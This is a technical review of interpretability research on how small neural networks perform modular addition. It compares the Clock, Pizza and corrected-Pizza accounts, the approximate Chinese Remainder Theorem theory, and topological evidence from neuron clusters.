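| 120° | 0.50 | +0.19 | 0.69 |
| 180° | 0 | +0.37 | 0.37 |

In an ideal Clock, the total would be the same in every row. The correction only narrows its range from 0–1 to 0.37–0.71, partly by lowering the already high scores of pairs that are close together.

The value 0.37 is chosen to reproduce both puzzling figures. With this much correction on every circle, the Clock formula would explain about 98% of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula about 86%. The value also fits what Yip and colleagues found inside the neurons. To produce a correction of this size, the secondary wave needs only about 16% of the main wave's amplitude, or between 2% and 3% of the variance in the neuron's input. So the neurons can be almost pure single-frequency waves while their combined output is far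 from a pure Pizza. This idealized calculation assumes evenly spread phases and the same relative correction on every circle.

The correction makes a large difference to close decisions. For 30 + 4 = 34 on circles of frequency 3, 17 and 44, the ideal Pizza gives the right answer a lead of only about 0.07, and the correction raises it to about 0.46. The Clock's lead is 1.06.

### A correction that needs no multiplication

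The correction looks as if it requires a and b to interact, but a standard identity turns it into two separate parts:

−cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = −½cos(w_k(2a − c)) − ½cos(w_k(2b − c)).

One part of the correction depends on a and c, and the other on b and c. A purely linear path through the network can therefore compute the correction, which is why it can pass through the linear half of ReLU. The identity also shows that the correction lowers the scores of 2a and 2b, the two wrong answers that the Pizza algorithm favors.

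On the 12-hour clock, this correction is enough to solve 1 + 7, which no pure Pizza can do. Both 2a and 2b are 2 (mod 12), so the correction gives the lowest score to 2 and the highest to the number opposite it on the circle, 8, which is the right answer. For 2 + 8, both 2a and 2b are 4 (mod 12), and the opposite number is 10, again the right answer.

Secondary waves of this kind are common but not universal. Across Yip and colleagues' 151 networks, the second-largest wave had twice the main frequency in about 84% of neurons. But when He and colleagues started each neuron in their ReLU networks with a single frequency, small waves appeared in the input weights at three and five times that frequency, and not at twice.

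One possible reason is that the analysis by He and colleagues covers early training, when each neuron develops almost independently of the others. The decoys are a property of the combined logits, so training may not start to reduce them until many neurons contribute to the same answers. Their network also used every available frequency, which may have made a correction less useful. Most of Yip and colleagues' networks used three to five out of 29. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

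A network can also get Clock-like logits without any correction if it has separate weights for its two inputs. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained such networks for p = 113 with 2,000 neurons. Each neuron had one phase for a and another for b, and its output phase approached their sum. The doubled phase is the special case where the two input phases are equal.

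Separate phases for a and b change which input pairs (a, b) a neuron handles badly. If the phases are φ for a and φ′ for b, the neuron's input contains the factor cos((w_k(a − b) + φ − φ′)/2), which is zero at a different value of a − b for each value of φ − φ′. If the two phases vary independently across a large group of neurons, these weaknesses average out and the logits follow the Clock formula. Wang and colleagues include independent random phases in a sufficient condition for a ReLU network to perform modular addition. Clock-like logits could therefore come from a Clock, a corrected Pizza or a set of neurons with independent phases.

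### The "accompanying pizzas"

Zhong and colleagues had seen signs of the correction before Yip and colleagues explained it. Each of the three weaker circles in Model A's embedding is paired with a main circle and has twice its frequency. Zhong and colleagues called these weaker circles "accompanying pizzas".

Their formula for a partner's contribution takes the midpoint of a and b on the circle of frequency 2k, compares it with c's position on the circle of frequency k, and reverses the sign. Written out, this is

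−cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

which has the same form as Yip and colleagues' correction. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each partner circle in Model A, the formula explained between 97.2% and 97.7% of the variance in the logits. Despite the name, a partner circle does not run a second Pizza, because it needs no absolute values and no doubling of the midpoint's angle.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the partners contributed little to Model A's answers. The three partners alone gave an accuracy of only 16.7%, and removing them from the trained network made little difference. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that the partners help early in training and that weight decay then shrinks them.

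That conclusion relies on the higher of two reported accuracy figures for the main circles, 99.7% (about 10 wrong answers out of 3,481) rather than 91.4% (about 300). The two figures may come from different changes to the network. The lower one comes from keeping only the first six principal components. According to an appendix, the higher one comes from removing the partner circles, which could leave other small components in place.

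Even the higher figure doesn't conflict with Yip and colleagues' findings, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. A correction can greatly increase the right answer's lead without changing any prediction. Yip and colleagues note that their network would work with the absolute-value half of ReLU alone. The loss depends on how much probability the network gives to the right answer, so training continues to reward a larger lead after every answer is correct. Training therefore favors keeping a correction that hardly affects accuracy.

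### Did circle isolation hide the correction?

Isolating one of Model A's main circles also removes its partner and any correction the partner provides. This could explain why the isolated circles look like purer Pizzas than the complete network Yip and colleagues studied.

The explanation is plausible but remains an inference, because Zhong and colleagues did not report how well either formula fits Model A's complete logits. They also used a weight decay of 2, compared with 0.01 for Yip and colleagues, so Model A may have had a much weaker correction by the end of training. In that case, the isolated circles would be representative of the whole network.

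Model A's low distance irrelevance doesn't settle the matter either, because the Pizza's contribution to the correct logit and the correction to that logit both depend only on a − b.

A better test would be to fit the two-part formula to Model A's complete logits, then fit it again after deleting only the three partner circles. If isolation hid a sizable correction, B_k would be substantial in the first fit and nearly zero in the second. Researchers could run the same test on networks trained with different amounts of weight decay to see whether strong decay removes the correction.

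### What kind of mixture?

Saying that a network runs a mixture of algorithms could mean several things. One is that it runs the same algorithm on several circles and adds the results. The evidence for this is strong, since networks typically use several frequencies and lose accuracy when left with only one. Zhong and colleagues describe such networks as running multiple imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. The copies differ only in frequency, so there is still just one procedure to explain.

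Yip and colleagues found that a network can also combine a main computation with a correction. In such a network, the mixture is inside each frequency group, and often inside individual neurons, because the same neurons carry both the main wave and the secondary one. One could correctly call the network a Pizza because of how it doubles the angle, or a Clock because of its logits, but each label leaves out a measurable part of what the network does.

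A single network may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Zhong and colleagues suggested this because their two metrics changed gradually as they raised the attention rate, which implied that some networks lay between the two algorithms. They did not identify a network that worked this way.

The gradual change has other possible explanations. At intermediate attention rates, each head passes on both a sum and a product, so every circle could be partly Clock and partly Pizza. The correction could also vary in strength with the attention rate. All of these would give intermediate scores, because both metrics summarize the whole network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found similar first-layer neurons under uniform and ordinary attention, which casts further doubt on the idea that some circles run Clock while others run Pizza.

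The transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered may come closest to a mixture. Its attention multiplied the inputs at frequencies 35 and 52 but left the products for 14, 41 and 42 to the ReLU layer. The circles for those last three frequencies might work like corrected Pizzas, but there is little sign of the secondary waves they would need at double the frequency. The embedding had only six prominent frequencies, and none of the five main ones is double another, even allowing for mirror images. Secondary waves can be weak, however, so they may have been present without standing out.

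Researchers could use circle isolation to test whether different circles run different algorithms in networks near the changeover from Pizza to Clock, provided that they kept each main circle together with its partner. They could then fit the two-part formula to each pair and measure how much multiplication the attention heads do at the pair's frequency. If Zhong and colleagues' conjecture is right, some circles would depend on products from attention, while others in the same network would work equally well with the attention weights fixed at ½.

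## Do all these networks share one abstract algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks, Pizzas and mixtures of the two are different ways to carry out a single, more general procedure. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after a theorem about recovering a number from its remainders. In their account, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that best fits all the groups.

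### Adding with remainders

The Chinese Remainder Theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 15 = 3 × 5. To add 8 and 11 modulo 15, one can work with their remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Both numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 2 + 2 = 1 (mod 3), so the answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. Their remainders when divided by 5 are 3 and 1, which add up to 4, so the answer must also be 4, 9 or 14. Only 4 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees that exactly one number from 0 to 14 fits any such pair of remainders.

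Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. Circles can represent cosets too. With modulus 15, a circle of frequency 5 has three positions, one for each remainder after division by 3, and a circle of frequency 3 has five, one for each remainder after division by 5. If a network adds the cosine scores from these two circles, the total is 2 for 4 and 1.31 for the next-highest candidates, 10 and 13.

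McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks with composite moduli to learn this. Early results looked promising, but often only one of a network's frequencies matched a factor of the modulus. One network, for modulus 91 = 7 × 13, used frequencies 35, 42, 25 and 8. The circles for 35 and 42 each have 13 positions, which correspond to exact cosets, but 25 and 8 share no factor with 91. The researchers found no meaningful difference between neurons that matched exact cosets and those that didn't, so they looked for a looser definition that would cover both.

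### Approximate cosets

Suppose a circle has frequency 15. If the modulus is 60, adding 4 to a number rotates it by exactly one turn, so 0, 4, 8 and so on all share a position. If the modulus is 59, adding 4 rotates it by 60/59 of a turn, or one full turn plus 6.1°, so numbers that differ by 4 are neighbors on the circle. An approximate coset is a run of such neighbors, for example 51, 55, 0, 4 and 8. Since 59 is prime, it has no useful exact cosets, but a neuron on this circle responds similarly to these five nearby numbers.

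For a prime modulus p and a frequency k, the step between neighbors is the number d for which k × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The table applies this to the three main frequencies of Model A, the Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues. It lists 15 in place of 44, its mirror image. The correct answer is 34, the sum of 30 and 4.

| Frequency | Step between neighbors | Numbers within four places of 34 |
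|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 13, 14, 15, 33, 34, 35, 53, 54, 55 |
| 15 | 4 | 18, 22, 26, 30, 34, 38, 42, 46, 50 |
| 17 | 7 | 3, 6, 13, 20, 27, 34, 41, 48, 55 |

Only 34 appears in all three rows. The rows have sharp cutoffs, but a network adds up scores that fall gradually with distance from the right answer. In an ideal Clock with these circles, the runners-up are 14 and 54, each scoring 1.94 out of 3. They are next to 34 on the first circle and five places away on the second. Only the circle of frequency 17, where they are 14 places away, separates them clearly from 34.

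### Renaming the numbers

A neuron of frequency 3 and one of frequency 15 look quite different when plotted against the numbers 0 to 58. To compare them, McCracken and colleagues rename the numbers. Multiplying every number by 15 (mod 59) keeps all the sums true, and it turns 4 into 1, 8 into 2 and 12 into 3. The circle of frequency 15 then has the numbers in their ordinary order, and a wave with 15 cycles becomes a wave with one. (The formula printed in the paper applies the renaming in the wrong direction.)

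They did this for one neuron each from Model A, Model B and a network without attention. After renaming, all three neurons' inputs followed much the same single wave.

Renaming makes any two single-frequency neurons comparable, but it can't make all networks alike, because it changes every frequency at once. For p = 59, the renaming that turns frequency 3 into 1 also turns 17 into 14 and 15 into 5. There are 3,654 possible sets of three frequencies, and they fall into 126 types that no renaming can turn into one another. Renaming also preserves relationships between frequencies, such as that between a main frequency and its double.

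### Simple neurons

The account rests on a model of what each neuron does. A simple neuron receives

cos(w_k(a − s)) + cos(w_k(b − s′)),

where s and s′ are the values of a and b to which it responds most strongly. Its output weight for candidate c is a positive multiple of cos(w_k(c − s − s′)), so it gives most support to the candidate s + s′.

Suppose that k = 15, s = 10 and s′ = 20, so that the neuron's output weight is largest for 30. The input 14 is one place from 10, the input 24 is one place from 20, and their sum, 38, is two places from 30. The neuron responds almost as strongly as it can, and its output weight for 38 is 98% of its weight for 30. In general, if a and b are each a few places from s and s′, the distance from the right answer to s + s′ is at most the sum of those two distances. A strong response therefore raises the outputs for a neighborhood of answers that contains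 the right one. Combining many neurons of one frequency centers that neighborhood on the right answer, and combining frequencies distinguishes the right answer from its neighbors.

To test the model, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks with p = 59 for each of four widths (512 to 16,384 neurons) and three designs: transformers with uniform attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and networks without attention that place the two embeddings side by side. A single frequency fitted the neurons' inputs well, and the fit improved with width as secondary frequencies faded.

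They also trained networks with one to four layers of 1,024 neurons, using ten learning rates and many levels of weight decay, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then replaced each neuron with its fitted formula. For a large share of the combinations, all ten networks still answered everything correctly.

In networks without attention, sums of waves in a and waves in b (first-order waves) were enough to fit the neurons at every layer. In transformers, fitting the neurons after the first layer also required second-order terms. These are waves in a + b, such as cos(w_k(a + b)), which contain products of a's coordinates and b's coordinates. In two-layer transformers, the share of second-layer neurons that first-order waves fitted best varied with the training settings and came close to 100% only in a small part of the range.

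In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues contrast their first-order fits with the second-order fits that Nanda and colleagues reported for neurons in a one-layer transformer. The fits differ partly because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs after the ReLU, while the simple-neuron model describes the inputs to the ReLU. Both fits can be good for the same neuron.

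The replacement test is also less demanding than it looks. A single-frequency fit would remove the weak secondary waves that Yip and colleagues found, even though those waves clearly change the logits. It would still explain about 97% of a neuron's input and probably leave every answer correct. Measuring the change in the logits would show whether the simple neurons reproduce the network's computation or only its answers.

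Some neurons don't fit the model. In networks without attention trained on modulus 91, about a quarter of training runs produced small groups of neurons that mixed several frequencies, usually multiples of a single one. McCracken and colleagues call these fine-tuning neurons. In one network, deleting a group of four of them hardly affected accuracy.

### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies are enough. They assume that a network picks m frequencies at random and that each contributes a score of cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the right answer gets a total of m. They then ask when the right answer will lead every other candidate by more than a fraction δ of that total, with probability at least ρ. Their Theorem 4.7 gives the condition

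m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln p. For p = 59, ln p is 4.08, so five frequencies give at least a 50% chance of a lead of about 0.78 out of 5. Raising that chance to 95% takes seven frequencies. A 50% chance of a lead of half the total takes ten.

These numbers are estimates, not strict guarantees. The proof replaces each cosine with a parabola, which makes wrong answers look slightly worse than they are, and it treats the frequencies as if they could take any value. Another step makes the bound too cautious. For m = 5, the volume estimate used to derive the theorem gives about a 95% chance of success, not 50%.

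The theorem shows only that a number of frequencies proportional to ln p is enough. A standard counting argument shows that a network also needs that many. If each of two circles is divided into seven equal arcs, there are 49 combinations of arcs, so with 59 numbers, at least two must share the same arc on both circles. Adding the difference between these two numbers to any right answer gives a wrong answer less than a seventh of a turn away on both circles. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of circles, so the number of circles must grow in proportion to ln p to keep the right answer's lead above a fixed fraction of the total.

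A network can still succeed with fewer frequencies by using larger weights, which increase the correct answer's lead over each wrong answer. McCracken and colleagues note that single-frequency solutions exist but rarely appear in training.

Their measurements fit the prediction. They trained transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013 and networks without attention with moduli from 3 to 4,999. Logarithmic curves fitted the number of frequencies very closely. For moduli p near 90, the networks had about 4.5 frequencies, which is close to ln p. According to *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, transformers with uniform attention and those with ordinary attention follow nearly identical curves.

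As the modulus p grew in these experiments, the researchers also gave the transformers longer embedding vectors and lowered the learning rate and weight decay. They trained on all the pairs for p = 7 but only about 23% for p = 4,013. Separate runs with 128 to 8,192 neurons suggest that the number of frequencies grows at most logarithmically with p at a fixed width, although wider networks use fewer frequencies.

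The theorem also assumes a Clock's logits. An ideal Pizza would probably still need only a logarithmic number of circles, but more than a Clock needs for the same worst-case lead, because its leads are much smaller for some pairs. If trained networks with uniform attention were pure Pizzas, and the number of circles was set during training by the lead required, these networks should use more circles. The nearly identical curves suggest that at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

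The choice of frequencies isn't entirely random. For modulus 91, networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to use 1 or 4. This makes sense because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is only twice as far away on the circle with double the frequency, so adding the second circle does little to rule it out.

### Networks that use every frequency

Some networks use every available frequency. These networks have a single hidden layer and one-hot inputs, which represent each number as a list of p entries with a 1 in that number's place and 0 elsewhere. They have no embedding table, so each neuron has its own weight for each number.

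*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a complete set of weights for such a network. Each neuron has one frequency, random phases for a and b, and an output phase equal to their sum. The neurons square their inputs, and the unwanted waves mostly cancel, much as they do in the majority voting of He and colleagues. For p = 59, the remaining waves in a + b − c, summed over all 29 frequencies, add up to 29 for the right answer and exactly −0.5 for every wrong answer.

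Gromov then trained networks of this design, and they learned nearly the same solution, even with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The trained phases canceled the unwanted waves better than random phases would.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, offer an explanation of why training finds this solution. It is based on the margin, the right answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer across all input pairs, for a given total size of the weights. For networks whose neurons square their inputs, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons (232 for p = 59), they proved that the largest possible margin requires every neuron to have a single frequency and the network to use all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. An earlier theorem shows that the best solutions approach the largest margin when the penalty on the weights is very weak. The result depends on a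 particular penalty and applies less exactly to ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, where a typical neuron had about 90% of its strength in one frequency for p = 71.

The network in which He and colleagues found every frequency also had one-hot inputs.

McCracken and colleagues found that, for moduli from 59 to 66, adding either a trainable embedding table or a second hidden layer greatly reduced the number of frequencies a network used. This explains an apparent conflict between earlier papers, since the transformers that used only a handful of frequencies all had trainable embeddings. Adding more layers reduced the number slightly further, even though the loss improved. The researchers suggest that later layers correct errors by repeating the same computation, but they have not proved this.

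They don't know why the number drops. Lack of space can't be the reason, because 29 circles need 58 dimensions and the embeddings had 128. Weight decay might be the reason. An embedding table followed by a layer of weights amounts to two tables multiplied together, and penalizing the size of both tends to favor products with few independent directions. That would favor fewer circles, but the explanation needs a direct test.

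The drop may also be less sharp in networks without attention. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) measured the strength of each frequency in trained embeddings for p = 97. The five strongest frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the total strength in a transformer, but about 75% in two networks without attention. These figures come from one training run per design.

### What would count against the theory?

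According to McCracken and colleagues, the abstract algorithm chooses a logarithmic number of random frequencies and sets the phases of each frequency's neurons so that they pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer. This description covers the Clock, the Pizza, a Pizza with a correction, and a network whose neurons have independent phases for a and b.

The definition of an approximate coset is very permissive. It doesn't limit the length of the run, so a set could include half or even all of the circle. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that any neuron with a sinusoidal input satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, and that the real support for the theory is therefore the evidence that neurons are sinusoidal.

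That is still a substantive claim. If b is fixed and p = 59, a neuron could be active for any of about 6 × 10¹⁷ sets of values of a, but only about 100,000 of those sets are runs of neighbors on some circle. A network that memorized the addition table would almost certainly fail the test. The networks in which Muşat found numbers arranged on a grid would almost certainly fail too, if their neurons respond to grid positions rather than angles. Morwani and colleagues constructed a network that answers every sum correctly without concentrating on a few frequencies. They argue that training doesn't reach such solutions because the solutions have smaller margins.

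One-hot networks with a single hidden layer are hard to classify because they use (p − 1)/2 frequencies, not a logarithmic number. If the algorithm requires a logarithmic number, these networks don't implement it. They do if that number is only a minimum, but then the measured growth in frequencies can't be used to test whether a network follows the algorithm.

McCracken and colleagues also treat opposite results about exact cosets as support for the theory. Across 5,000 networks with modulus 66, they found a preference for frequencies that give exact cosets, which they call strong evidence that networks try to behave like the Chinese Remainder Theorem. They found no preference across 100,000 random seeds with modulus 91, or with the prime modulus 89, and they call this strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. The results may be compatible, since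 66 allows circles with only two or three positions, which need far fewer neurons, whereas the smallest circle for 91 has seven. But neither result helps much to distinguish the theory from the simpler claim that networks use several circles.

### Does a shared template make the Clock and the Pizza the same?

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the Clock from the Pizza by their nonlinear operations, which the abstract algorithm doesn't specify. Two networks can therefore both follow the abstract algorithm but use different nonlinear operations.

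The difference between the Clock and the Pizza disappears in McCracken and colleagues' sketch of the exact theorem. The sketch assigns one neuron to each possible remainder of a + b, so each neuron's input has to be a wave in a + b. But a simple neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. With remainders modulo 3, a simple neuron that responds most strongly to the pair (0, 0) receives 2 from that pair but −1 from (1, 2), although both pairs sum to 0 (mod 3). Turning separate waves in a and b into a wave in a + b is the main difficulty of the task, and the Clock and the Pizza do it differently.

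The paper replies that an algorithm is a template that allows different implementations, as breadth-first search does. It accepts that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute a network's features, and says that it uses "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, whereas earlier papers used the word for a circuit of one frequency. This use is reasonable, but the comparison with breadth-first search is imperfect. Changing how a program stores its queue doesn't change the order in which it visits points, whereas an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza produce different logits for the same inputs. The paper also places its account at Marr's computational level, which describes a system's goal. Networks could agree at that level and still use different algorithms in Marr's sense.

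*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations* makes the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza circuits are "specific instantiations of the same mechanism". The shared template can't establish this, but the simple-neuron fits provide direct evidence about it. If first-layer neurons receive the same kind of input under ordinary and uniform attention, then attention isn't doing the multiplication that was supposed to define the Clock. This is a claim about implementation, which can be tested further by examining the shapes formed by groups of neurons with the same frequency.

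The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but no independent group appears to have published a direct rebuttal or replication. He et al. cite it among several papers that found circular features, and explain their own networks through majority voting. Much of the follow-up comes from the same researchers. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) extends the account to tasks in which each input is a list of numbers and the network adds matching entries modulo p. It reports that neurons again respond only to coset structures, and describes the overall procedure as a multidimensional Chinese Remainder Theorem.

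## Do networks with ordinary attention really compute a Clock?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that transformers with ordinary attention run the same algorithm as transformers with uniform attention, not a Clock. They accept that a Clock of the kind Zhong and colleagues described is possible in theory, but write that it "does not occur naturally in practice".

This claim is about the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it. They attribute the multiplication to attention, so the ReLU layer should receive a point already at the angle w_k(a + b). In a Pizza, the ReLU layer receives the midpoint of a and b and still has to double its angle. The inputs to the ReLU layer should therefore differ between the two algorithms, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined them.

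### From neurons to shapes

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues sorted each network's neurons into clusters by main frequency and studied each cluster as a whole. For one pair (a, b), the inputs to a cluster of 100 neurons are 100 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 100-dimensional space. With p = 59, the 3,481 pairs give 3,481 points. For a Clock, these points would form a circle, with all the pairs that share an answer at the same point. For a Pizza, they would form a filled disc, because midpoints lie inside the circle.

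Their theorem predicts the shape on the assumption that every neuron in the cluster is simple. With x = w_k a and y = w_k b, a simple neuron with phases φ and φ′ receives

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ′) = cos x·cos φ − sin x·sin φ + cos y·cos φ′ − sin y·sin φ′.

The phases are fixed for each neuron, so the input pair affects the result only through four numbers:

(cos x, sin x, cos y, sin y)

Each neuron takes its own weighted sum of these four numbers, so adding neurons doesn't add dimensions. As a and b vary, the four numbers trace out a torus, because a runs around one circle while b runs independently around another.

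If the two phases match in every neuron (φ = φ′), the sum simplifies to

(cos x + cos y)·cos φ − (sin x + sin y)·sin φ.

Now only two numbers matter, cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the shape is the Pizza's disc.

Adding the torus's third coordinate to its first and its fourth to its second flattens it into the disc. On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 give the torus point (0.5, −0.866, 0, 1), which becomes (0.5, 0.134), or twice the midpoint (0.25, 0.067). The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are different points on the torus, at (0.866, 0.5, −0.866, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.866, −0.5, −0.866), but both land on (0, 0) in the disc. A network with only a disc therefore can't distinguish one pair of opposite numbers from another, as a network with a torus can.

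There is a range between the theorem's two cases, matching phases and independent phases. If a neuron's phases differ by g, a fraction cos²(g/2) of its input's variance lies in the disc and the remaining sin²(g/2) lies in the torus's other two dimensions. A difference of 11.5°, about two positions on a circle with p = 59, puts only 1% of the variance outside the disc. Independent phases put half of it there on average.

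### Discs in networks labeled as Clocks

The most direct evidence comes from two networks that Zhong and colleagues trained and released, one Pizza and one Clock, presumably Models A and B. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied principal component analysis to one frequency cluster in each. In both, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance and the points filled a disc. A network that adds its embeddings gave the same result. In a network that concatenates them, the first four components explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus.

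The 99% figure alone would not rule out a Clock, because a circle also has only two dimensions. The points also fill the inside of the circle, which is strong evidence against a Clock in this cluster, but a network can process different circles in different ways. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, attention multiplied at only two of the five main frequencies.

According to an online summary of the conference version, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made a broader comparison. For each design, they measured how similar the first-layer inputs were to the ideal shapes, using centered kernel alignment, which gives a score from 0 to 1.

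| Network | Disc | Torus | Clock's circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the embeddings | 0.998 | 0.706 | about 0 |
| Uniform attention | 0.988 | 0.699 | about 0 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.974 | 0.689 | 0.012 |
| Concatenates the embeddings | 0.707 | 0.994 | about 0 |

A perfect disc scores 0.707 against a torus because it has two of the torus's four dimensions, so the torus scores near 0.7 don't mean that the transformers are partly toruses. The score of 0.012 is roughly the share of the variance that comes from waves in a + b, since the two nearly match when that share is small. Ordinary attention therefore seems to supply about 1% of what these neurons receive in the form that a Clock needs.

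Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared phases directly. They sampled neurons from many one-layer networks and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most strongly. If a simple neuron's phases match, that pair has a = b. They repeated the analysis with each neuron's center of mass, an average position weighted by the strength of its input. (The main text describes 703 networks drawn from four designs, whereas the appendices describe 703 of each design.)

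Under both kinds of attention, most neurons peaked at or near a = b. In networks that add their embeddings, almost all did, because adding treats a and b identically. Neurons in transformers are slightly less constrained, probably because the skip connection around attention gives b a second route to them. In networks that concatenate their embeddings, the peaks were spread widely.

The appendix table of discrepancies gives a distance of 0.034 between the two attention types, compared with 0.289 between adding and concatenating networks. The caption of the corresponding figure gives 0.024 for the attention types. The two attention types are therefore similar, but a permutation test easily detected a difference between them.

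### Counting holes

For networks with up to three layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Betti numbers. The first Betti number of a shape counts its separate pieces, the second counts the loops that cannot shrink to a point within the shape, and the third counts its enclosed hollows.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

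A torus has two loops, one around the ring and one around the tube, and its hollow is the inside of the tube.

A set of 3,481 separate points has no holes in this sense until we choose which points to connect. Persistent homology connects points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and tracks which holes last over a wide range of distances. Holes that soon disappear are probably just gaps between points.

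With 100 random seeds per model, the first layer mostly formed a disc in adding networks and both kinds of transformer, and a torus in concatenating networks. From the second layer on, the transformers and adding networks had either a disc or a circle, while the concatenating networks had a circle. Ordinary attention produced somewhat fewer discs in later layers than uniform attention did.

Some logits also appeared to form discs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked some of these by hand and found that each had a small hole that the method had missed. They describe the usual shape of the logits as an annulus, a ring with some thickness. This fits the corrected Pizza that Yip and colleagues found. The logits of a pure Pizza with p = 59 reach almost to the center, but the correction keeps them away from it.

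To explain why such different first layers lead to similar logits, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all the networks approximate one map from the torus to the circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

With the torus coordinates filled in, these are the addition formulas for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), which the Clock computes. So they deny only that attention produces something close to the sum of the angles, not that networks end up with it.

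*Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a 2026 follow-up, uses this map to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network fail. As predicted, the most effective changes were concentrated at the network's own frequencies. Clocks and Pizzas both depend on those frequencies, so this result doesn't help distinguish between them.

### What do the older metrics measure?

If the two attention types run the same algorithm, we need to explain why gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance seemed to separate them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the scores and found that the two types overlapped substantially. They concluded that the metrics only detect whether neurons have different phases for a and b.

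A short calculation supports part of this. In a concatenating network with one circle and many simple neurons, whose phases for a and b are independent and evenly spread, rotating a's point has the same effect on the logits as rotating b's point by the same angle. The gradient for a therefore makes the same angle with a's point as the gradient for b makes with b's point, so the angle between the gradients equals the angle between the points, w_k(a − b). The gradients' cosine similarity is cos(w_k(a − b)), as in an ideal Clock, and it averages 0. The correct logits also don't depend on a − b. By both metrics this network looks like a Clock, although it has no attention and no neuron receives a product.

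Low gradient symmetricity is therefore not evidence that attention multiplies. But in a transformer the metrics may detect more than phases, because attention weights that respond to the inputs can also make the gradients asymmetric. The discrepancies that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report suggest that something like this happens.

| What they compared | Uniform vs. ordinary attention | Adding vs. concatenating | Ratio |
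|---|---|---|---|
| Where neurons peak | 0.034 | 0.289 | 12% |
| Neurons' center of mass | 0.021 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.77 | 1.38 | 56% |

If gradient symmetricity depended only on phases, two designs with nearly the same phases should have nearly the same scores. But the gap between the attention types is more than half as large as the gap between adding and concatenating. The ratios are rough because the discrepancy measure does not grow in proportion to the difference between two distributions, but gradient symmetricity still stands out from the other three rows.

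The same tables make it hard to group the transformers with the adding networks. One section heading calls adding networks and both kinds of transformer "nearly the same", but the conclusion in an appendix, based on the older metrics, is that the transformers are "far from vector addition". Measurement may partly explain the conflict, because almost all the neurons in adding networks have exactly matching phases, and the discrepancy measure can be large when one distribution is a sharp spike and the other is slightly spread out.

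### Products that the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that every neuron in a cluster is simple, which already rules out a Clock, so it can't show that Clocks don't occur. A simple neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. A Clock's attention would produce a wave in a + b, and no weighted sum of waves in a and waves in b contains one, whatever their phases. The case against the Clock therefore depends on the evidence that neurons are simple.

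That evidence is good but has exceptions. McCracken and colleagues found that simple waves fit first-layer neurons very well, including those in transformers with ordinary attention. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in an appendix that some first-layer neurons under ordinary attention receive both a simple wave and a wave in a + b at the same frequency. When they add up a cluster's activity, the effect appears as faint patches away from the a = b line. They describe attention as a nonlinear layer too weak to give every neuron a wave in a + b.

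Their two large-scale tests would probably miss such neurons. Suppose that a neuron receives

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) + ε·cos(x + y + 2φ),

where the last term is the Clock's contribution and ε is its strength. All three terms are largest when x and y both equal −φ, so the neuron peaks at a = b however large ε is. The phase comparison would count it as an ordinary Pizza neuron.

The hole counts could also miss a weak wave in a + b. In a disc, all exactly opposite pairs share the center. A weak wave would spread them into a small ring, ordered by their sums. The shape would then be a Möbius strip, which has one loop, like a circle. But persistent homology had already missed small loops in the logits, and this loop would be small too. The similarity scores are a better test because they measure waves in a + b directly.

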